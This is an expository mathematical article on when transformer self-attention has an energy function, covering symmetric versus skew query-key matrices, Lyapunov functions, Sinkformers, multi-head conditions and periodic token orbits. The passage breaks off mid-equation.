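# Asymmetric query-key matrices and when self-attention has an energy function

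## Attention scores, couplings and energy functions

Self-attention lets each position in a text draw on the others inside a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector, a list of numbers. For every pair of tokens, an attention head computes a score that governs how much the first token takes from the second. The score for token A attending to token B usually differs from the score for B attending to A.

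Physicists can describe a system of interacting units by its energy, a single number for the whole state that falls as the units move. If the energy falls whenever anything moves, the system can never return to a state it has left, so it cannot cycle. Mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have applied this description to attention, mostly assuming that a pair of tokens has the same score in both directions. Ordinary training does not enforce this symmetry. Whether attention still has an energy without it depends on how energy is defined and which tokens are allowed to move.

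### One attention head

The standard form of attention comes from *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Write x_i for the vector of token i. A head multiplies it by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and by another learned matrix W_K to get a key, k_i = W_K x_i. The query stands for the information token i is looking for, the key for the information it has on offer. The score of token i attending to token j is the dot product of q_i and k_j. A function called softmax then turns the scores of one query into positive weights that add up to one:

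A_ij = exp(β q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(β q_i · k_m)

Vaswani and colleagues set the scale factor β to one over the square root of the number of entries in a query, which is 1/8 for their 64-entry queries. They suspected that without this scaling, the dot products of vectors with many entries would grow so large that the softmax would leave almost no gradient for training. In physics terms, β is an inverse temperature. At β = 0 every token gets the same weight, and as β grows the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring token.

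Using the attention weights A_ij, the head adds Σ_j A_ij V x_j to token i. The value matrix V combines the head's value and output weights and determines what a token passes on when another token attends to it. The head computes where to read from separately from what to move. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its method for reverse-engineering small transformers on this separation.

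Models that generate text from left to right add a causal mask. Before the softmax, the mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero. The weight matrix A is then lower triangular, meaning that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The direction of the score still matters, because the same head must score "dog" attending to "the" in one sentence and "the" attending to "dog" in another.

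The attention score is q_i · k_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j = x_i^T W x_j, where W = W_Q^T W_K is the query-key matrix, so W_Q and W_K affect the attention weights only through their product. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) treats W as a bilinear form, a kind of generalised dot product whose value can change when the two tokens swap places. Practical programs don't build W because that would waste a great deal of computation. In the 2017 model, it would be a 512 by 512 matrix of rank at most 64.

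The 2017 design adds a position vector to each token at the start, so x_i already contains the token's place in the text and the same W applies to every pair. Many later models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that grow with position. The score then also depends on the distance between the tokens, so *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) assigns such a head a different bilinear form at each distance.

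### The symmetric part and the skew part

Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and a skew part:

S = (W + W^T)/2,  T = (W − W^T)/2,  W = S + T

S gives a pair of tokens the same score in both directions, while T gives the two directions opposite scores. For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) be two tokens, and let W have rows (2, 3) and (−1, 1). Then S has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), T has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and the scores are as follows.

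| Score | from W | from S | from T |
|---|---|---|---|
| a attends to b | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b attends to a | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| a attends to itself | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| b attends to itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column contains zeros because x^T T x = 0 for any skew matrix T, so a token's score with itself comes entirely from S. With the full matrix and β = 1, token a puts 73% of its attention on b, and b puts 12% on a. Removing T changes these figures to 27% and 50%, so a then attends mainly to itself instead of b.

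The squares of the entries of S sum to 7 and those of T to 8, which add up to 15, the sum for W. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) includes the short proof that the sums for S and T add up to the sum for W for every W, so we can measure what share of a head is skew.

Even with the symmetric matrix S, the attention weights in the example are unequal (27% one way, 50% the other), because the softmax normalises each query's scores separately. Unequal attention weights are therefore no evidence that W is asymmetric. The arguments about energy concern the symmetry of W.

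Replacing W by S also usually raises the rank. For a head whose queries have n numbers, W has rank at most n. O'Desky proves that when n is at most half the length of the token vectors, S generically has 2n nonzero eigenvalues, half of them positive and half negative, and finds exactly this in all 9,512 heads of fourteen trained models. An ordinary head of the same width therefore could not compute the scores that S gives.

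### Layers as steps in time

An energy falls as something moves, and it is not obvious what moves in a transformer. The answer usually given is the tokens, as they pass from layer to layer. Each layer adds an update to the vectors it receives, X_{k+1} = X_k + F_k(X_k), where X_k collects all the tokens at layer k. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reads the layer number k as a clock and each update as a small step of motion. In the limit of many small steps this becomes a differential equation, and for a single head it takes the form

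dx_i/dt = P_i ( Σ_j A_ij V x_j )

The operator P_i removes the part of the update that would lengthen or shorten x_i, which keeps the token on a sphere. It is an idealised version of the normalisation step in real transformers. The equation omits the feed-forward layers, which act on each token separately, and its basic version has only one attention head.

This reading is literally true only for models that apply the same weights at every step. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, which is why F carries the index k. If layer 3 moves the tokens downhill on some energy landscape, layer 4 has its own matrices and landscape, so it need not continue the descent. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) allows for this by letting the matrices vary with time. Most results about energies instead assume constant matrices, as Geshkovski, Letrouit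 and colleagues did in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) to get clear theorems.

Some models do have constant weights. The language model ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so Geshkovski and colleagues could run a 24-layer version for 48 layers, and the token vectors formed tighter clusters with depth. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) lists more recent "looped" models of this kind, including some that become more accurate on reasoning problems when they run for more rounds. But these models still update in finite steps, and a step that is too long can overshoot a minimum and raise the energy. A theorem about continuous time therefore does not automatically apply to them.

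### Gradient flows, Lyapunov functions and the derivative test

Suppose the state of a system is a vector x and its velocity is dx/dt = F(x). The motion is a gradient flow if there is a scalar function E with

dx/dt = −∇E(x)

so that x always moves in the direction of steepest descent. (With a plus sign it climbs, which changes nothing of substance.) "Steepest" depends on how one measures distance. The general form is M(x) dx/dt = −∇E(x), where M(x) is a symmetric, positive definite matrix, the metric, that may vary from place to place.

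A weaker requirement is that the system have a Lyapunov function, a scalar function L that never increases along any trajectory. Every system meets this requirement trivially, because L can be constant. A strict Lyapunov function is more useful because it decreases everywhere except at points where the system is at rest. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) compares the state to a ball that can only roll downhill, and notes that the ball could keep rolling forever on a flat stretch, which strictness rules out.

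In a gradient flow, E is itself a strict Lyapunov function, but a system with a strict Lyapunov function need not be a gradient flow. For example, the solutions of dx/dt = −x + y and dy/dt = −x − y spiral in to the origin. The squared distance x² + y² falls at the rate 2(x² + y²), so it is a strict Lyapunov function. The system is still not a gradient flow, because a gradient flow with a smooth metric cannot spiral near a resting point.

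A flow dx/dt = F(x) is a gradient flow in the ordinary metric only if the Jacobian of F, its matrix of partial derivatives, is symmetric at every point. This is because if F = −∇E, the derivative of F_i with respect to x_j is −∂²E/∂x_i∂x_j, which stays the same when i and j are swapped. On a space without holes the converse also holds, so a symmetric Jacobian guarantees that some E exists. For a linear system dx/dt = Mx the Jacobian is M itself, so the system is a gradient flow exactly when M has no skew part.

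Now apply it to

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −x

The Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Its off-diagonal entries are 1 and −1, so the system fails the symmetry condition. A solution that starts at (r, 0) is x = r cos t, y = −r sin t, which goes around a circle of radius r once every 2π units of time. The symmetric part of the Jacobian is the zero matrix, so a model built from it would have no motion, with dx/dt = 0 and dy/dt = 0.

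*Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) assumes a symmetric score matrix. It acknowledges that trained matrices need not be symmetric, but expects the symmetric part to "determine the asymptotic behavior", meaning where the tokens end up. This is true of the spiral, where the symmetric part alone leads straight to the origin and the skew part only bends the path, but false of the circling system. Neither example is an attention head, but together they show that the expectation needs an argument specific to attention.

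A system that fails the test may still be a gradient flow under another metric, because the test assumes the ordinary one. *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* (2026) explains that attention with a symmetric W and a matching V is a gradient flow only under a metric that depends on the tokens' positions. A closed orbit is stronger evidence, because a strict Lyapunov function would have to decrease all the way round it and still return to its starting value. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, can therefore conclude from a single periodic motion that no metric turns the system into a gradient flow. This argument requires a single-valued energy. Minus the angle decreases steadily as a point rotates round a circle, but the angle gains 2π on every lap, so it is not a single-valued function of the state.

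### Where the expectation of an energy comes from

The search for energy functions in neural networks goes back to John Hopfield's 1982 paper on associative memory, which, as Krotov and colleagues recount, tied the storage of memories to the physics of magnets. Hopfield's network has units s_i with values +1 or −1 and symmetric couplings, w_ij = w_ji. Its energy is E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j. The stored memories lie at low points of E, and recall lowers the energy from a damaged version of a memory to the intact one. Each unit in turn takes the sign of its input, Σ_j w_ij s_j. This input depends only on w_ij, but the change in E when unit i flips depends on the average of w_ij and w_ji. With symmetric couplings the two are equal, so no flip can raise the energy. If w_12 = 1 and w_21 = −1, unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite value of unit 1, and updating them in turn cycles the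 pair through all four of its states indefinitely. Much later, Ramsauer and colleagues described attention as a modern form of Hopfield network, with the query as the damaged pattern and the keys as the stored ones. The picture of attention as descent on an energy landscape owes a lot to that description, in which the stored patterns are fixed.

### Three meanings of "energy"

Much of the disagreement over whether attention has an energy comes from using one word for three different functions.

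The row energy is defined for a single query. If each key j has energy −x_i^T W x_j, the softmax weights of query i are exactly the Boltzmann distribution over the keys at temperature 1/β. Mireles James adds that these weights strike the best balance between high scores and an even spread of attention, with β setting the relative weight of the two. This holds for any W, symmetric or not, because each row is normalised separately. It does not imply anything about how the tokens move. In the two-token example above, the pair a and b has energy −3 in the row of a and +1 in the row of b, so no single energy describes the pair. O'Desky writes the softmax weights as the gradient of a convex function of the scores, which is not an energy landscape for the tokens.

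The conditional energy does concern motion, of one token only. Let x move while the tokens y_1, …, y_n that it attends to stay fixed, and define

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ_j exp(β x^T W y_j)

The downhill direction of this function is Σ_j A_j W y_j, where A_j is the weight that x gives to y_j. This equals the head's output when V = W, a condition known as tied weights. W can have any degree of asymmetry, because x enters only as a query and never as a key. This is the setting of memory retrieval from fixed keys.

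A joint energy has to fall while all the tokens move together. The usual candidate, which Rigollet writes with W equal to the identity and the opposite sign, adds up a term for every ordered pair:

E(x_1, …, x_n) = −(1/2β) Σ_i Σ_j exp(β x_i^T W x_j)

Each token now appears in two roles, as the query in its own row and as a key in the other tokens' rows. Changing x_i therefore affects both what it receives from the other tokens and what they receive from it. The attention update for x_i depends only on the scores x_i^T W x_j, where x_i is the query, but the gradient of the joint energy with respect to x_i also includes the scores x_j^T W x_i, where x_i is a key. The two sets of scores are equal when W is symmetric.

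## When attention does descend an energy: symmetric and tied weights

If W is symmetric and the weights are tied, so that V = W, the joint energy falls as all the tokens move together. The proof takes a few lines of calculus. The only complication is that the softmax denominator makes the tokens move at speeds that do not match the slope of the energy.

### The gradient of the pair energy

With s_ij short for the score x_i^T W x_j, the joint energy reads

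E = −(1/2β) Σ_i Σ_j exp(β s_ij)

Now differentiate it by x_i. In the terms with s_ij, x_i is the query, and the derivative of exp(β s_ij) is β exp(β s_ij) W x_j. In the terms with s_ji, x_i is a key, and the derivative of exp(β s_ji) is β exp(β s_ji) W^T x_j. The self-score s_ii contains x_i twice and contributes one piece of each kind. Adding everything up gives

−∂E/∂x_i = ½ Σ_j [ exp(β s_ij) W x_j + exp(β s_ji) W^T x_j ]

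When W is symmetric, the two pieces for each j are equal, and the formula shrinks to

−∂E/∂x_i = Σ_j exp(β s_ij) W x_j

This is the attention update with V = W, except that the exponentials are not normalized to sum to one. Attention without its softmax denominator is therefore a gradient flow of E in the ordinary metric. The same is true on the sphere, because P_i removes the same component from both sides.

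Multiplying V by a positive constant changes only the speed. With V = −W, the tokens climb E instead of descending it. Geshkovski and colleagues call the case W = V = I attractive and the case W = I, V = −I repulsive. For W = I, they prove that E is lowest when all the tokens coincide and highest, among all distributions over the sphere, when the tokens spread out evenly.

### Putting the denominator back

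Let Z_i = Σ_m exp(β s_im) be the softmax denominator of row i. Because this denominator varies between rows, the attention weight from token i to token j can differ from the weight from j to i even when W is symmetric. Token i moves at 1/Z_i times the velocity it would have under steepest descent in the ordinary metric.

The mismatch appears in the earlier example, where the tokens a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) lie on the unit circle, β = 1, and W and V both equal the symmetric matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

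| | Token a | Token b |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator Z | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Steepness of E along the circle | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Speed under attention | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The tokens move towards each other. The energy falls more steeply when a moves, but b moves faster, so the pair does not follow steepest descent in ordinary distance.

The energy falls all the same. The downhill slope for token i is Z_i times its velocity, so the chain rule gives

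dE/dt = −Σ_i Z_i |dx_i/dt|²

Every Z_i is positive because it is a sum of exponentials, so E falls whenever any token moves. This makes E a strict Lyapunov function. In the example, E initially falls at a rate of 10.1 × 1.0² + 5.4 × 1.5², or about 22.

Geshkovski and colleagues go a step further and recover a gradient flow by changing the measure of distance. Ordinarily, the squared length of a joint movement is the sum of the squared lengths of the individual movements δ_i. They replace it with

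Σ_i Z_i |δ_i|²

so that each token's movement counts with that token's own weight. Moving a now costs 10.1 per squared unit and moving b costs 5.4. Steepest descent in such a metric divides each slope by its cost, which gives 10.1/10.1 = 1.0 for a and 8.2/5.4 = 1.5 for b. These are the speeds under attention. In the general form M(x) dx/dt = −∇E, the metric M has the denominators Z_i along its diagonal, and it changes as the tokens move because every Z_i depends on all of them.

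The new metric shows that the tokens cannot spiral into rest, because its weights Z_i are smooth and positive everywhere, including at resting points. A strict Lyapunov function alone does not show this, since the spiral in the previous section had one and still spiraled into the origin.

### The theorem and its consequences

Mireles James gives the fullest statement, for a single head with constant matrices, β > 0 and no mask. Tokens move in continuous time on an ellipsoid x^T G x = 1, where G is symmetric and positive definite. If W is symmetric and W = GV, then attention is a gradient flow of the pair energy in a metric weighted by the Z_i. Every trajectory converges to an equilibrium both forward and backward in time, so the only periodic orbits are the equilibria themselves.

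On the unit sphere, G is the identity and the condition reduces to V = W. In practice, tokens lie on an ellipsoid because normalisation layers rescale each token to a fixed length and then multiply each entry by a learned gain. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains, then G = Γ⁻² and the value matrix must be V = Γ²W. This ties V to W through the fixed factor Γ², and V is usually not symmetric. Geshkovski and colleagues report that the gains in ALBERT XLarge v2 have a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008, which makes the ellipsoid very nearly a sphere.

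A symmetric W does not guarantee an energy function if V is unconstrained. When all tokens sit at the same point x, the attention weights do not matter, because every token contributes the same vector Vx. If V rotates the plane by 90 degrees, the whole cluster circles forever with period 2π, whatever W and β are. Mireles James proves this for three tokens and for every 2 by 2 value matrix with complex eigenvalues (on the unit circle).

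Proving that the tokens come to rest also takes more than a falling energy, because they could slow down and still wander indefinitely along a spiral valley whose floor sinks less and less. A theorem that Łojasiewicz published in 1963 rules this out for real-analytic functions, which equal their own power series near every point. Sums of exponentials are real-analytic. Near a resting point with energy E*, the slope of such a function is at least C|E − E*|^θ for some constants C > 0 and θ < 1. It follows that (E − E*)^(1−θ) falls at least in proportion to the distance the tokens travel, so their path has finite length and converges to a point.

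Where the tokens end up depends on W. For W = V = I, Geshkovski and colleagues show that tokens converge to a single cluster from almost every starting position. This holds at any β when the token vectors have three or more entries, a case they credit to other researchers. When the vectors have two entries and so lie on a circle, the proofs cover β up to 1 and β above a constant times n², where n is the number of tokens. For other symmetric matrices, the outcome depends on the eigenvalues. *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* proves that tokens starting within a suitable cone line up with the leading eigenvector, provided that its eigenvalue is positive and larger in absolute value than all the others. If all the eigenvalues are negative, two tokens generally end up at opposite points along the eigenvector of the most negative one. In the example, tokens a and b both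 come to rest at an angle of 31.7 degrees, the direction of the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, 2.62, while E falls from −7.8 to −27.4.

Tokens can take a very long time to come to rest. Geshkovski and colleagues prove convergence rates that shrink like e^(−β) as β grows, and in their simulations the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly. The theorem assumes unlimited depth, so a network with a few dozen layers may end long before its tokens settle.

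### Distributions of tokens and Sinkformers

Prompts vary in length, so mathematicians often replace the list of tokens with a distribution μ over the sphere and study how it moves. They usually compare distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the amount of mass moved times the square of the distance it travels. In the resulting geometry, attention with a symmetric W and V = W is not a gradient flow. Geshkovski and colleagues credit the proof to *Sinkformers* (Sander and colleagues, 2022).

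The reason is again the denominator. In a Wasserstein gradient flow, the velocity at a point x is the downhill gradient of a function that measures how much the energy changes when a little mass arrives at x. For softmax attention, the velocity at x is the gradient of (1/β) log Z(x), where

Z(x) = ∫ exp(β x^T W y) dμ(y)

Adding a small mass at y changes log Z(x) in proportion to exp(β x^T W y)/Z(x), and adding the same mass at x changes log Z(y) in proportion to exp(β x^T W y)/Z(y). If both changes came from one energy, they would have to be equal, because an energy doesn't depend on the order in which mass is added. They are equal only where Z(x) = Z(y). This argument extends the symmetry test for the Jacobian to distributions.

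Geshkovski and colleagues report that Sander and colleagues found two ways to restore the symmetry, one of which is to drop the denominator. If tokens can move anywhere in space, their velocities then grow exponentially with the size of the tokens, and the equation can stop making sense. This problem doesn't arise on the sphere, where Geshkovski and colleagues prove essentially the same clustering results with and without the denominator.

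The other way, which gave Sinkformers their name, replaces softmax with Sinkhorn's iteration. This scales each row of the matrix of exponentiated scores to sum to one, then each column, and repeats until the rows and columns all sum to one. If the scores are symmetric, so is the resulting matrix. The table below applies the three normalisations to the tokens a and b.

| Normalisation | Weight of b for a | Weight of a for b | Wasserstein gradient flow? |
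|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.72 | yes |
| Softmax | 0.27 | 0.50 | no |
| Sinkhorn | 0.38 | 0.38 | yes |

Whether softmax attention is a gradient flow here depends on the choice of distance. It becomes one if the distance weights the movement of mass at x by Z(x), just as it did for individual tokens. Geshkovski and colleagues only sketched this version. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* proves that the weighted distance is well defined and that the distribution follows the energy's steepest slope with respect to it. The long-time result is weaker than for a finite list of tokens. The distribution comes arbitrarily close to resting states at a suitable sequence of times, but the result does not establish whether it settles on one of them.

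### Several heads

A transformer layer adds up the outputs of several heads, each with its own matrices W_h and V_h. The natural candidate for an energy is the sum of the heads' pair energies. Pendharkar (2026), in *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention*, proves that this sum is an energy if every W_h is symmetric (score symmetry) and V_h = W_h (value alignment), however the heads overlap. But the equation of motion in this theorem has no softmax denominators. A further theorem restores one denominator per token, shared by all the heads.

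Real heads normalise separately, and then the summed energy can rise even when both conditions hold. Take a single token at x = 1 on a line, with β = 1 and two heads, W_1 = V_1 = 1 and W_2 = V_2 = −2. The token can attend only to itself, so both heads give it weight one and push it with velocities 1 and −2. It moves left at speed 1. The summed energy is

E = −½ [ exp(x²) + exp(−2x²) ]

and at x = 1 its slope is about −2.4, so it rises as the token moves left. The denominators of the two heads are e and e⁻². The gradient of the energy therefore gives the first head about twenty times as much influence, relative to the second, as attention does. In this case the function x² falls, so the example rules out the summed energy but not every energy.

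Tomihari and Karakida handle separate denominators by keeping the heads out of each other's way. Let u_i^h be the output of head h for token i, and Z_i^h its denominator. The summed energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = −Σ_i ( Σ_h Z_i^h u_i^h ) · ( Σ_h u_i^h )

If the outputs of different heads are orthogonal, the cross terms vanish and the remaining sum, −Σ_i Σ_h Z_i^h |u_i^h|², is never positive. To guarantee orthogonality, Tomihari and Karakida build each W_h from two blocks of orthonormal columns and require the blocks of all heads to be mutually orthogonal. With H heads and token vectors of length D, each block has D/(2H) columns, so the 2H blocks together span the whole space. Each head has half the rank that an ordinary head of width D/H could have.

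The value matrix in their result is the symmetric part of W_h. W_h itself is not symmetric, because the two blocks of a head are orthogonal. The result therefore requires that the skew parts vanish on the space spanned by the starting tokens and that the symmetric parts map that space into itself. The tokens are also not projected onto a sphere, so they can grow without limit while the energy keeps falling, and the result does not imply that they come to rest.

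Orthogonality between heads also affects whether each head's energy falls. Pendharkar's condition is W_h W_g = 0 for any two different heads. If each W_h is also an orthogonal projection, every head's energy moves in the right direction off the sphere and without denominators. On the sphere this can fail, because the operator P_i subtracts a multiple of x_i from the summed output. The size of that multiple depends on all the heads, so each head affects the energies of the others even when their subspaces are orthogonal. Pendharkar gives a bound on this interference under which each head's energy still moves in the right direction, but the bound breaks down as the tokens cluster. The paper also derives a critical temperature for the bound, for heads whose matrices are multiples of the identity. Two such heads cannot satisfy W_h W_g = 0, so we cannot use that temperature to determine where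 the per-head theorem applies.

### How much of this a trained transformer satisfies

Ordinary training imposes none of these conditions on the weight matrices. Mireles James points out that a random matrix almost never meets them exactly. For a 512 by 512 matrix W, symmetry requires 130,816 pairs of entries to be equal, and V = W adds a condition for each of the 262,144 entries of V.

Pendharkar shows that the summed energy still moves in the right direction when each V_h differs slightly from W_h, as long as the difference stays below a threshold proportional to the speed of the tokens. As the tokens slow down, the threshold drops to zero, and any nonzero fixed mismatch eventually exceeds it. The guarantee is then lost, so it can't be used to show that the tokens settle. As for orthogonal heads, Pendharkar's introduction puts the angles between head subspaces in trained transformers at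 70 to 85 degrees, without citing a measurement. If that is right, the heads are fairly close to orthogonal but not exactly orthogonal.

The causal mask in models that generate text violates another assumption. The gradient of the joint energy would make an earlier token's update depend on later tokens, but the mask removes that dependence, even if W is symmetric.

The assumption that tokens lie on a sphere or an ellipsoid is more realistic, at least for models that normalise every token after each layer. The assumption of continuous time may also be a minor problem, since Geshkovski and colleagues say the same techniques extend their results to discrete steps. Few models other than ALBERT and the looped models use the same weights in every layer.

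ALBERT is perhaps the closest match to the theorem's assumptions among trained language models. It uses the same weights in every layer, has no causal mask and keeps its tokens almost on a sphere. But it also has many heads, feed-forward layers and unconstrained matrices, so the theorem does not cover it. The clusters that form in ALBERT are not evidence of an energy, because Geshkovski and colleagues saw similar clusters in simulations with random query, key and value matrices, which satisfy neither the symmetry condition nor the tying condition.

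## Why an asymmetric query-key matrix breaks the energy

The proof for symmetric W used the symmetry only once, to merge two sums in the gradient of the pair energy. When W is not symmetric, the sums stay separate, and attention computes only one of them.

### The missing reaction term

The previous section gave the downhill direction of the pair energy for any W:

−∂E/∂x_i = ½ Σ_j exp(β s_ij) W x_j + ½ Σ_j exp(β s_ji) W^T x_j

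If V = W, the sum with W is the attention update before normalisation, apart from the factor ½. The sum with W^T is a reaction term, which moves a token because other tokens attend to it. A token would have to follow both sums to descend the energy, but attention has no reaction term, although some architectures add one. Physicists call interactions without a reaction term non-reciprocal.

In the running example, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), β = 1 and W has rows (2, 3) and (−1, 1). Token a attends to b with a score of 3, and b attends to a with a score of −1. The table shows how much the other token contributes to the downhill slope of the energy along the circle.

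| | From attending to the other token | From the other token attending to it |
|---|---|---|
| Token a | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Token b | 0.4 | 20.1 |

Almost all of the slope at b comes from a attending to b, which doesn't affect how b moves under attention. If S replaces W, the two columns agree, at 1.4 for a and 2.7 for b.

The missing term also appears in the rate at which the energy changes. Let r_i stand for the sum Σ_j exp(β s_ji) W^T x_j. With V = W and tokens on the sphere,

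dE/dt = −½ Σ_i ( Z_i |dx_i/dt|² + r_i · dx_i/dt )

When W is symmetric, the two terms in the bracket are equal, and the formula reduces to the one in the previous section. When W is not symmetric, the product r_i · dx_i/dt can be negative and outweigh the first term.

This happens when V and W both equal J, the purely skew matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which turns every vector anticlockwise by 90 degrees. Two tokens on the circle at angles θ_1 and θ_2 then have scores sin(θ_1 − θ_2) and sin(θ_2 − θ_1), and at β = 1 their energy is −1 − cosh(sin(θ_1 − θ_2)). If they start 45 degrees apart, both move anticlockwise, the one ahead at a speed of 0.80 and the one behind at 0.90. As the gap closes, the energy rises from −2.26 towards −2.

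### A proof for attention without the denominator

A rising pair energy shows only that this particular function fails. To rule out every function whose ordinary gradient gives the attention update, we can apply the derivative test. Without the softmax denominator, and with tokens free to move anywhere in space, the update is

F_i = Σ_j exp(β s_ij) V x_j

Take two different tokens i and j, and differentiate the update of each by the position of the other:

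∂F_i/∂x_j = exp(β s_ij) [ V + β V x_j x_i^T W ]

∂F_j/∂x_i = exp(β s_ji) [ V + β V x_i x_j^T W ]

If F were a gradient, these two matrices would be transposes of each other for all token positions. Two choices of position are enough to determine the conditions this places on V and W.

Put both tokens at zero. The exponentials equal one and the terms with β vanish, which leaves V = V^T.

Now put both tokens at the same point x. The two exponentials are equal and cancel. Since V is symmetric, the condition becomes

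(Vx)(W^T x)^T = (W^T x)(Vx)^T

Such a product of a column and a row is symmetric only if the two vectors are parallel or one of them is zero. So W^T x must be parallel to Vx for every x. If V has rank two or more, W^T must be a constant multiple of V, and since V is symmetric, W is symmetric too. If V has rank one, the condition at equal tokens still allows some asymmetric W, but comparing the derivatives at unequal tokens excludes them. If V = 0, the tokens do not move.

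Together with the calculation in the previous section, this shows that for β > 0 and nonzero V, attention without the denominator is an ordinary gradient flow in free space if and only if V is symmetric and W is a scalar multiple of V.

The proof leaves open the possibility of a Lyapunov function, or of a gradient flow in some other metric. Softmax attention with a symmetric W and V = W also fails the ordinary derivative test, because of its denominators, but it still descends the pair energy. A suitable metric might therefore also make attention with an asymmetric W a gradient flow. The proof also places tokens at zero, which is impossible on the sphere.

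### Coordinate changes and transposition

A change of coordinates can make some asymmetric matrices symmetric, so it might seem to offer another way to recover an energy function. In the linear system dx/dt = Mx, substituting x = Ry turns M into R⁻¹MR. If M has rows (1, 4) and (1, 1), doubling the second coordinate gives the symmetric matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1).

The query-key matrix transforms differently because it multiplies a token on each side. The score x_i^T W x_j becomes y_i^T (R^T W R) y_j, so the new matrix is R^T W R and its skew part is R^T T R. If R is invertible, R^T T R is zero only when T is zero, so a change of coordinates cannot remove the skew part. In two dimensions, R^T T R equals T multiplied by the determinant of R, so the change only rescales the skew part.

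When Mireles James replaces an ellipse of tokens with a circle, the value matrix changes by the first rule and the query-key matrix W by the second. A suitable R can therefore make some asymmetric value matrices symmetric, but no R can make an asymmetric W symmetric.

Changing the energy function does not help much either, if the new function has the same general form. Suppose an energy adds up some function f of the scores over all ordered pairs:

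E = Σ_i Σ_j f(x_i^T W x_j)

Since x_i^T W x_j = x_j^T W^T x_i, replacing W by W^T only changes the order of the terms in the sum. The energy therefore stays the same for any f, but the attention weights change. In the running example, the pair energy is −15.3 under both W and W^T. Switching from W to W^T lowers a's attention to b from 73% to 5% and raises b's attention to a from 12% to 88%.

The skew part does affect the value of this energy, which is −7.8 for S alone. But reversing the sign of T turns W into W^T and leaves the energy unchanged, so the energy contains no information about which token attends to which. This argument holds only if the sum runs over all ordered pairs and uses the same f for each. It does not apply to energies that treat each query's row separately, such as a sum of the logarithms of the softmax denominators. The gradient of such a sum still has a reaction term,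 because every token appears as a key in the other rows.

### Three tokens that never come to rest

A single periodic orbit rules out every strict Lyapunov function, and therefore gradient flow under any metric. In Mireles James's example, three tokens at the same point follow such an orbit under ordinary softmax attention, for any W and β, when the value matrix has complex eigenvalues. If these are p ± iκ with κ > 0, the orbit is a circle with period 2π/κ. Nearby trajectories approach it if p is positive and move away from it if p is negative.

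One of the value matrices in the paper is

V = 0.20 I + 2.30 J

with rows (0.20, −2.30) and (2.30, 0.20). Mireles James pairs it with a different query-key matrix in the simulations, but since the result allows any W, we can set W = V. The weights are then tied, and of the conditions in the theorem for symmetric attention, only the symmetry of W fails.

When the tokens coincide at a point x, each receives the vector Vx = 0.20x + 2.30Jx. The projection onto the circle removes the part along x, and the part along Jx moves the tokens round the circle at a speed of 2.30, so one lap takes 2π/2.30, or about 2.73 units of time. Small gaps between the tokens shrink to 58% of their size on each lap, so the orbit attracts nearby trajectories.

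This system therefore has no strict Lyapunov function, and it is not a gradient flow of a single-valued energy in any metric. It could still have a function that stays constant on the orbit and decreases elsewhere. Such a function could be used to show that the tokens gather into a cluster, but not that the cluster comes to rest.

The symmetric part of both V and W is 0.20 I. When this matrix replaces V and W, the tokens still gather into a cluster, but the cluster then stops moving because the vector 0.20x has no component along the circle.

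The cycle shows that attention can lack an energy when the query-key matrix W and the value matrix V are the same asymmetric matrix, but it does not show that the asymmetry of W is the cause. W has no influence on tokens that coincide, so the cluster circles exactly as before if we replace only W by its symmetric part. The cluster stops if we instead replace only V by its symmetric part. The value matrix can therefore prevent attention from having an energy even when W is symmetric.

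Li, Maranzatto and colleagues (2026) find more cycles of this kind in *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers*. They study linear attention on the circle, where each weight is the score divided by the number of tokens, with no exponential. When W = I and V is a positive multiple of I plus a multiple of J, the tokens gather into two clusters at opposite points, and the clusters keep rotating. Li and colleagues compare this with looped transformers, in which other researchers have seen the repeated block's output follow a consistent cycle.

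A second family in the same paper keeps W = I and gives V the rows (v, w) and (−w, −v), with v and w positive. When v is less than w, the equations have a conserved quantity, and almost every starting state leads to endless oscillation. When v is at least w, the tokens settle at two fixed opposite points. With w = 1, for example, raising v from 0.9 to 1.1 stops the oscillation, even though W does not change.

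### Cycles caused by the query-key matrix

To blame W, we need a cycle with a symmetric V. Li and colleagues prove that one exists for linear attention with V = I. Their result describes the limit of infinitely many tokens, starting from a particular family of smooth distributions over the circle. They follow the average of e^(2iθ) over all token angles θ, a complex number z. Its absolute value is 0 when the tokens are spread evenly and 1 when all of them lie at one point or at two opposite points. It obeys

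dz/dt = ¼ (1 − |z|²) [ (p + iq) z + c ]

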